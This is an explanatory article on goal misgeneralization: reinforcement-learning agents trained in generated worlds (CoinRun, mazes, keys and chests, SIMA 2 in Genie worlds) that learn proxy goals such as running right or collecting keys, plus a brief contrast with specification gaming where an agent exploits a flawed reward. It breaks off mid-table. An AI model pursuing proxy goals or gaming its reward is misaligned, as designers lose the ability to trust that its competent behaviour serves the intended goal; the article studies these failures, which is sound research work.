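# Hidden spurious correlations in generated training worlds and the goals agents learn from them

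## What is goal misgeneralization, and how are training worlds generated?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded, even though the reward was correct. It can happen whenever two goals call for nearly the same behaviour during training. The agent may learn either goal, and if it learns the wrong one, the error doesn't show until the agent reaches a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. One agent trained on video-game levels with a coin at the far right end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

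The training worlds determine which goals coincide in training. People used to design these worlds themselves or write programs that laid them out. Developers have begun to use models instead. A language model writes the code for a world, or a model trained on video generates the world frame by frame as the agent moves through it. These models can produce a practically unlimited number of worlds, of which a person could inspect only a tiny fraction.

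### A green sign over the exit

A hypothetical agent has to find its way out of buildings. Its designer asks a generator for thousands of indoor scenes (offices, shopping centres, stations) and rewards the agent for reaching the exit. The designer never mentioned signs, but nearly every exit in the generated scenes has a lit green sign above it, and hardly anything else in them is both green and lit. After training, the agent gets out almost every time. It may have learned to head for exits or for green signs.

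The basic vocabulary fits onto this case:

- A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Example: on seeing a green glow down the left-hand corridor, turn left.
- *Reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. Here it is 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 for everything else.
- *Return* is the reward summed over a whole attempt, often with later rewards discounted: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gets out on its hundredth step has a return of about 0.37.
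- A *generator* is whatever produces the training worlds, and a *level* is one world drawn from it, such as a single office floor with its desks, doors and exit.
- The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, as the reward expresses it: reach the exit.
- A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but for different behaviour elsewhere: reach the green sign.
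- An *incidental feature*, or nuisance variable, is anything that varies between worlds and should not matter to the goal, such as the carpet, the lighting or the colour of the sign.
- A *spurious correlation* is a statistical tie between a feature and the reward that holds in the training worlds but need not hold elsewhere. Green light goes with reward in the generated offices. It does not in a building with red exit signs, or in a station where a pharmacy has a green cross over its door.

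### Three neighbouring failures

An agent can also do badly in a new place because its skills fail there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, so following the partner worked very well. At test time, the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering neatly around obstacles while its negative reward mounted, although it could observe that reward. In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. Following the anti-expert was goal misgeneralization, and it led to a far lower score than standing still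 or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a wrongly specified reward. If the designer of the exit-finding agent rewarded it for every second with an exit in view, it might learn to stand in front of a door and look at it. The designer could fix this by rewriting the reward. The spheres agent's reward needed no rewriting, because it was positive only when the agent visited the right sphere next, and the reward function kept returning correct values while the agent followed the anti-expert.

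Mesa-optimization, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, refers to a trained model that itself runs an optimization, searching through options for the one that best meets an objective of its own. Goal misgeneralization describes behaviour and does not assume any such internal search. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. A sign-seeking agent would count whether it plans routes to signs or only has reflexes that steer it towards green pixels. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is therefore one way to get goal misgeneralization, and perhaps the most worrying, but simpler mechanisms can also produce it.

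The two papers define goal misgeneralization differently. Shah and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent* with a goal if, with no further tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as performing the task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. They offer the account of capability as provisional, but it has the advantage of applying outside reinforcement learning. For example, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which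 has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was. The proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

Langosco and colleagues use probabilities, and stay within reinforcement learning. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in a test world. They compare two explanations of it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first mixture, p_agt(τ), sums over reward functions R that an agent might be optimizing, each with a prior weight η(R). The second, p_dev(τ), sums over "devices" d, policies that optimize nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. If an agent heads straight for the pharmacy's green cross from wherever it starts, its trajectories are likely under "maximize green light" and unlikely under most devices. One could also, in principle, use the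 posterior over goals, η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R), to calculate how strongly the agent's paths suggest that its goal is the sign rather than the exit. The mixtures have been computed explicitly in a gridworld. For large neural agents, the sums are more a way of thinking than a test anyone can run, and one of the likelihoods considered is intractable, according to the paper.

The definitions differ when an agent pursues the sign but can no longer reach the exit, for example because the new building has a type of door it cannot open. Langosco and colleagues would still count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

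Langosco and colleagues also name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training worlds must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test. Neither guarantees that the agent will misgeneralize. A generator that produces endless varied worlds meets the first prerequisite almost by design, so the risk depends heavily on what it keeps constant across those worlds.

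### What a designer can inspect

The oldest kind of generator is a procedure written by a person. One example is Procgen, the suite of arcade-style games that Langosco and colleagues adapted. In its Maze game, Kruskal's algorithm lays out the walls, and the program then puts a piece of cheese at a random spot. The researchers could change that rule so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, or anywhere within a corner region whose size they chose. In CoinRun, they could set the percentage of levels in which the coin appeared in a random place. Generators like these have named parameters, which a designer can read, count and alter. In the exit example, a line of code would set the sign's colour, and anyone who wondered about its effect could change it and train the agent again.

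Even when a program generates the training world, some regularities in that world are not named in the code. The coin in CoinRun stood at the right-hand end of the level, beside a tall wall, so "go to the wall" explained the agent's behaviour about as well as "go right". Langosco and colleagues had access to the whole program but still needed further experiments to choose between the two explanations.

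When a language model writes training worlds as code, as in OMNI-EPIC (Faldor et al., 2025), it also chooses the values, such as the position of an exit and the colour of its sign. The designer can read these values in each level's source code but can't inspect the rule by which the model picked a green sign. One green sign is unremarkable, and the pattern shows only across thousands of files. A script could count the sign colours in minutes, but only if someone thought to count them.

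A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will look like after each action, so it can serve as the environment without any files to inspect. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) takes a text prompt and returns a scene that a user or an agent can move through at 24 frames per second. It computes each frame from the description, the previous frames and the user's actions, with no explicit 3D representation. There is no list of objects and no variable for the sign, so a person or another model has to look at the pictures to learn what hangs over the exits.

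The designer controls what the prompt mentions, which may be very little. One sample prompt on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes the Royal Opera House just after a show, as seen by a member of the audience, and gives no other details. The model supplies the staircases, the carpets and whatever marks the way out. Another sample, for an illustrated city street, specifies that not all the cars should be taxis and that the people must not all look identical. Its writer had presumably seen streets full of taxis, or expected them. A prompt can break up a regularity in this way only if somebody has already spotted it.

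These kinds of generators are starting to merge. The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind as saying that hybrids are a promising path because they combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with pixel-level simulation. A hybrid might restore some structure that the designer can read, depending on how much of the scene the code determines.

### What agents have learned in generated worlds so far

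The most direct published case is SIMA 2, an agent that sees only the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team fine-tuned a Gemini model (one of Google's language models) mostly on recordings of people playing, then trained it further by reinforcement learning in games and research environments (*SIMA 2*, 2025). In the next stage, which the team calls self-improvement, the agent learns from its own attempts, and Gemini does two jobs that people or game code used to do.

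One Gemini model, the task setter, proposes instructions that look achievable from the current state. It can adjust them to what the agent does badly. Another, the reward model, scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 under a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided needless actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team tuned the rubric to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

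The team first ran this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, according to the reward model's scores. With the task setter switched on, it progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

The team then divided a set of photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3 into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. The tasks were mostly navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which included walking to a red mushroom. The paper describes Gemini's scoring for this stage but does not state whether the task setter chose the tasks, so the full loop of generated tasks and estimated rewards is clearly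 documented only in ASKA. The team calls the Genie 3 result a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

These results do not indicate that SIMA 2 learned a proxy goal, and the experiment was not designed to detect one. Moving from city to countryside would expose an agent that had come to rely on pavements or shopfronts, but not one that relied on a pattern Genie 3 produces in both settings, such as a tendency to place the named object in the middle of an open space. The reward is also estimated, so it could be wrong. If a reward model gave full marks for reaching a green sign with no exit beneath it, an agent that went to such signs would be pursuing what it was rewarded for. This would be an error in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

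Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. A single Genie 4 episode is short, though sources differ on the limit. The Indian Express reported that the model holds a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, while Google DeepMind's model page gave the limit as a few minutes of continuous interaction. When the model reached paying subscribers on 18 November, the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), cited the official page for a limit of about one minute. For longer runs, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* directs users to Genie 3, which now allows up to three minutes per generation.

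Users can edit a Genie 4 world while it runs by typing a change, such as different weather or a new character. A designer who suspected that the agent was relying on the green sign could try removing it this way during an attempt. The edit might disturb other things, since Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits, or as the viewer moves around. For example, an exit sign that was there when the agent entered the lobby may have changed by the time the agent turns back.

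Training agents in more generated worlds than anyone could look through is still an aim. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that Genie 2 could let future agents train in a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds", and Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the hope for Genie 3. At that launch, they showed that an existing SIMA agent could receive goals and move around in Genie 3 worlds, but the agent did not learn from them. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind lists agents such as SIMA learning new skills as a future application. The accompanying robotics experiment is a planning demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon breaks a task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as captions. Mynavi News describes one result, a simulated humanoid robot playing checkers. The published record therefore contains one agent that improved at navigation in one set of Genie 3 worlds.

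### Why full reward does not reveal the goal

Suppose every generated exit has a green sign. An exit-seeking policy and a sign-seeking policy then take the same steps on every training level and collect the same reward. Reward is the training algorithm's only feedback, so it cannot distinguish the two policies, even with another million levels from the same generator. Which policy emerges depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

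The two goals are still hard to tell apart when the sign marks nearly every exit instead of every exit. Suppose the sign is missing from one exit in a thousand, and the agent trips over furniture or runs out of time in 3% of levels whichever goal it has. The exit-seeker succeeds in 97% of levels. The sign-seeker succeeds in at least 96.9%, and probably slightly more, because it will sometimes reach an unmarked exit by accident. Over 10,000 evaluation levels, the standard error of such a success rate is about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. In practice, the designer has only one agent with one excellent score, and no second score to compare it with.

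New levels from the same generator do not help, because they have the same signs. A reviewer who watches 500 recordings of the agent has a 61% chance of never seeing an unmarked exit, and if one does appear, the agent's failure there looks like an ordinary mistake. In all the other recordings, the agent walks quickly to the exit and leaves. The signs do not look suspicious either, because real exits in much of the world have green signs over them. A reviewer who noticed the signs would probably attribute them to the generator's realism.

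## What did the CoinRun and maze experiments show?

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun in 2018 to study overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Researchers at the time usually trained and tested an agent on the same levels, so a high score could come from memory alone. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) presented CoinRun as a game with a practically endless supply of levels, so that an agent could be tested on new ones. CoinRun became the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization because its designers always placed the coin at the end of the level.

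### Two million levels, one place for the coin

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and the only coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand in between, and touching one kills the character. The only reward comes from getting the coin. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs 50 to 500 steps to get the coin.

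The generator turns a random seed into a level. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. With 2³² possible seeds, an agent can get a new level in every episode. Agents trained this way played about two million different levels.

Cobbe and colleagues trained other agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them all on new levels. They compared two networks across these sets. With the better network, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of the new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 98.0% of their training levels and 97.8% of the new ones, and with an unlimited supply of training levels there was no gap.

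The agents' 98% score was a success by the researchers' chosen measure. The generator varied the things that make the run difficult, and agents learned to run and jump through terrain they had never seen. But it always put the coin at the far right end of the level, in the test levels as well as in training. A policy of running right and dodging obstacles could therefore have scored the same 98% while ignoring the coin.

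The agent's view made the two goals still harder to separate. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on its character. Early in a long level, the coin is probably outside this image, and a coin-seeking agent would then also run right.

The same paper includes a game without this regularity. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered at random across the platforms of a larger level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to find them all. Cobbe and colleagues included it as a harder test of overfitting that requires exploration and memory, and they trained agents on it for two billion steps instead of 256 million. They did not use it to test what goal the ordinary CoinRun agents had learned.

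### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues, who first circulated their results in 2021, used the Procgen suite's version of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network had no memory of earlier frames.

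For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the character could reach and gave the agents no further training. Agents from several training runs with different random starting points all tended to run past the coin.

The researchers counted a capability failure if the character died or got stuck on an ordinary level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end. A character running right will sometimes bump into a coin in its path, so they also worked out how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end collected it somewhat more often than this baseline, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

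Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. At 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably than at 0%, and higher percentages helped further. Suppose an agent that runs for the end misses the coin in half of those 2,000 levels. It loses 10 points in 1% of all levels, or 0.1 points per level on average, so its training score still looks excellent. Over 200 million steps, a difference of about this size was evidently enough to change what the agent learned.

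The 2% figure is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 2%. In some of the 2025 paper's mazes, the failure persisted until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal does worse than pursuing the intended goal.

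Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory. They trained ten agents for each condition, kept the best version of each and tested it on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end during training, the agents failed in the same way. They then placed the coin at random within a stretch ending at the right-hand end of the level, and lengthened the stretch from one condition to the next. A stretch covering the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere, including in parts where they had never encountered one in training.

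Langosco and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere but moved it in few levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it in most levels but not far. Both remedies worked, probably for the same reason. An agent that simply runs to the end of the level overshoots some coins and gets no reward for them, however far back they are, so it has to learn to respond to the coin itself. It can then use the same response in the rest of the level, which it passes through on its way right.

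The two teams disagree slightly about how much the original agent responded to the coin. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to an agent trained with the coin at the end, its reward hardly changed. They concluded that it had been hitting coins by accident, whereas Langosco and colleagues had found agents hitting them more often than by chance. The difference may come from the algorithm, the network or the way each team set up its comparison.

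*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) gives some support to the stronger reading. They also trained CoinRun agents with PPO, but let them ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance. However, methods that triggered requests based on the agent's internal state did so only after the agent had made mistakes. That internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, in which case these methods could not detect that a coin was in an unfamiliar place.

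### Running right or reaching the wall

The agent might have learned to run right or to run to the tall wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by examining two parts of the network.

PPO trains a network whose two outputs share the layers that process the image. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* uses the current image to estimate the return still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more return than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less.

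The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, as it should be in training, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to interpret and don't rule out that the coin had some influence.

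To test the actor, they built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. An actor with the critic's preferences would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just short of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

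Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the two outputs tend towards different solutions given the same training data. This could happen because the outputs have to produce different things. The critic must produce a number that changes along the level. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.999, the discounted return is about 8.2 when the coin is 200 steps away and 9.9 when it is 10 steps away, ignoring the risk of dying and the rescaling of rewards in training. To predict this return, the critic needs some indication of how close the end is, and a tall wall is a very good one. The coin always stood next to the wall, so once the wall was in view, the coin added nothing to the estimate.

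The actor didn't need a landmark, because in most frames the best action included moving right, whether or not the wall was in view. It also never needed to learn to stop, because the episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin.

Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted its behavior at the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such mismatches between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

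### Cheese in the corner

The maze experiment used the same approach. The agent is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested them with it in random places. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The researchers next placed the cheese at random within a square region at that corner, and increased the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents did better on mazes with the cheese in random places as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because in a five-by-five region the cheese is exactly in the corner in only a small share of levels, so an agent that went to the corner and stopped there would usually fail.

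A slightly different policy, which heads for the upper right and then looks for cheese nearby, would earn nearly full reward for any region small enough to search at a glance. This may also explain why a modest spread of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. A CoinRun agent comes near the coin on its way right, wherever the coin is, while a mouse heading for the corner may take a branch that never goes near the cheese.

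*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) closely examined one of these maze agents, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, so the agent has to choose between them. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it went to the corner, and in some it reached neither.

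A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of cases. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so cheese that was close by in the picture attracted the agent even when a wall made the walk long. More than a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in other regions mostly followed the same pattern. These results fit a policy of going to the upper right and turning aside for cheese that looks near. The measured rate of misgeneralization therefore depends on the test mazes, and it will be much lower if the cheese usually lies close to the agent's route.

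Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through its layers, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, which correspond roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often steer the agent towards a chosen place by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, although this did not work for every place in the maze.

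So when this agent passed the cheese and went to the corner, its network had registered the cheese. Trinh and Nguyen found the opposite in CoinRun, plausibly because the training worlds differ. The mouse has to locate cheese that moves around a five-by-five region, while a CoinRun agent can reach a coin that never moves without registering it. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this difference, since both agents go to the reward's old location and leave the reward behind.

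Langosco and colleagues also used a maze-like grid of 20 by 20 squares to check their definition of goal misgeneralization in terms of agents and devices. They wrote the paths themselves instead of taking them from trained networks. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, the same as for a path to the true goal. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The calculation was feasible because every possible goal was a square on the grid.

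### Keys and chests

In CoinRun and the first maze, the proxy and the reward always coincided in training. The keys-and-chests experiment, based on an idea Matthew Barnett published in 2019, tested a looser connection. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It gets a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key, but not for picking up keys.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. At test time they reversed the ratio, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This detour delays the final reward and so reduces the discounted return. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while a chest remained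 unopened.

The researchers describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This proxy was easy to learn, even though the agent had often picked up a key and received nothing. Keys were found throughout the maze, each was a step towards a reward, and there were enough chests that the agent could concentrate on keys and still do well.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid game. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but each destroy one monster. The researchers trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step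 episodes had seen the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

A designer who looks only for features that accompany the reward in every level would miss cases like these. In both games the agent had the information it needed to tell the goals apart, but following the proxy reduced its reward too little during training for the proxy to disappear.

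### Later mazes and the limits of the evidence

The main follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 used mazes rather than CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game as small grids, with a similar network and the same training algorithm. They saw goal misgeneralization again when distinguishing levels were absent or rare, so the original results do not depend on the details of Procgen's code or graphics.

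In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained far more agents, 108 in all, to reach objects of a given colour and shape in eight-by-eight mazes, some with a single target object and others with one target after another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and gave every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so the last set of training worlds does not by itself determine what an agent pursues. Brown and Young call their setting a deliberately controlled toy.

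The networks in all of the work above were small and trained from scratch. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters, and it learned everything it can do with cheese by training in mazes. SIMA 2, by contrast, started from a Gemini model that had already learned from text and images, and people give it its goals in words. A model that has already learned what a coin is may be less likely to confuse it with the right-hand end of a level, but it may also bring in other associations from its earlier training. The CoinRun and maze results don't show which effect is larger.

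These experiments also don't show how common the failure is. Langosco and colleagues planted the correlation in the corner maze and in the keys and chests environment. In CoinRun the correlation came with the game, but they chose the game and built the test levels to expose it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were deliberately designed and so reveal little about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They suggest a more systematic study that would vary, at test time, each feature that stayed fixed in training and count how many lead to goal misgeneralization. A CoinRun level has many such features, and these experiments varied only a few.

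The remedies also relied on hand-coded generators. Langosco and colleagues knew they had to change the coin's position, and the program let them do so in exactly 2% of levels without changing the terrain or obstacles. Someone training an agent in a world model's scenes has no such setting, and may not know that the coin needs to move.

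## When several goals fit the training worlds, which one does the agent learn?

*Underspecification* means that many different models fit the training data equally well. The goal an agent learns then depends partly on the inductive biases of its architecture and training algorithm, and partly on which features are easiest to learn. The order of the training stages can also matter, as can the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels.

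Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. They suggest it may be easier because its features are simpler. A lit green rectangle looks much the same in every building, while an exit can be a revolving door, a fire door or a gap in a fence. The agent may also encounter the proxy more often than the reward itself, as with the keys in the keys-and-chests game. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. They also cite a 2010 result by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. Learning a proxy can therefore be useful as long as the agent stays in worlds like the training worlds.

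### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy was a location. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze where the reward, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random spot, so its location was not a usable cue. At test time, the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random spots, so the agent could match the reward's colour or its shape, but not both. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). "Collect lines" and "collect yellow things" both described the training reward perfectly, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

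Such agents may not care more about colour than shape, because they often could not see the red line they appeared to reject. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces this problem to the way the images are shrunk. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and reduces it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves two or three pixels per side for each square of the largest mazes. In a sample of these mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

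They then built a simpler maze that was always five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 of them. In a typical experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent walking to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

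All the agents had trained on the yellow line with the same procedure. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as before, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The explanation is that the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can find it with either. A red line does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that uses that grid goes to the yellow gem and seems to follow colour. A green line does appear there, with exactly the shape and brightness of the line from training, so the same agent may choose the line and seem to follow shape. An agent that uses the red grid would do the opposite.

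Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by offering agents a choice between a red line and a green line, which reveals the grid an agent relies on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This choice explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, a clear relationship but weaker than the researchers expected. Another result contradicts the simple account. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one grid is useful, and expected no ambiguity. But these agents also split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

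The background also seems to have mattered. Red and green lines gave quite different results against textured backgrounds but similar results against black ones. The game's textures use some colours more than others, which probably made one grid more useful than the other. Procgen's designers had randomized these textures, so a feature that varied from level to level and had nothing to do with the goal apparently influenced which goal the agents learned.

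Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour. A designer who trains only one agent cannot know whether it is typical. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work that found similar differences between language models trained from different seeds, and they warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour might not hold after retraining.

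### What 298 agents preferred

Brown and Young found more order in agents' preferences. Their preference scores predicted held-out choices 89.73% of the time on average, excluding near-ties, where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than ten percentage points apart. The average covers essentially all 298 agents. The main analysis used 108 of them, 12 trained on one coloured shape and 96 on one and then another. The other 190 trained with distractors, objects that look different from the goal and give no reward.

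In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. On average, the cross had the greatest influence of any feature, and black, the colour of the walls, had the least. But while an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

This is consistent with the yellow gem result. Brown and Young gave every square of the maze 16 by 16 pixels, enough to distinguish a cross from a ring. The line in the original test was at most a few pixels, and a network can't favour a shape it can't distinguish. The two studies of Procgen mazes also used a different network and different objects. Within a single experiment, agents chose red over a diamond but a cross over red, so there is no single answer to whether they prefer colour or shape.

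An agent's preferences can also be consistent and still be arbitrary. Brown and Young measured consistency within each agent by checking whether one that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared agents with each other. One seed can produce an agent that reliably ranks green above red, and another seed can produce one that reliably does the opposite. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list only one agent with circular preferences, and its margins were so slim that they attribute the result to chance. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each combination of goals, so they cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the training goals, although they argue that having many similar combinations partly makes up for this.

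### How an early goal holds back a later one

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else.
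2. Give the object a value, v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly training affects each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others.
3. Turn the value into a probability that the agent reaches the object instead of running out of time: P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
4. Adjust w in small steps to increase J = P + τh(P), where P is for the training goal. The term h(P) is the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when success and failure are equally likely, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The increase in v ends at 1/τ.
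5. For a second training stage, start from the w that the first stage left behind and repeat step 4 with the new goal.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

The last step fits 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. With the fitted τ of 0.698, v stops increasing at about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

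Each change to w is in the direction Sᵀφ, so training moves only those combinations of numbers that the current goal's features activate. It stops when the goal's total value is high enough, regardless of which feature supplies that value. A simplified case, in which every feature learns at the same speed, w starts at zero and the target value is 1, shows the consequences:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
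|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
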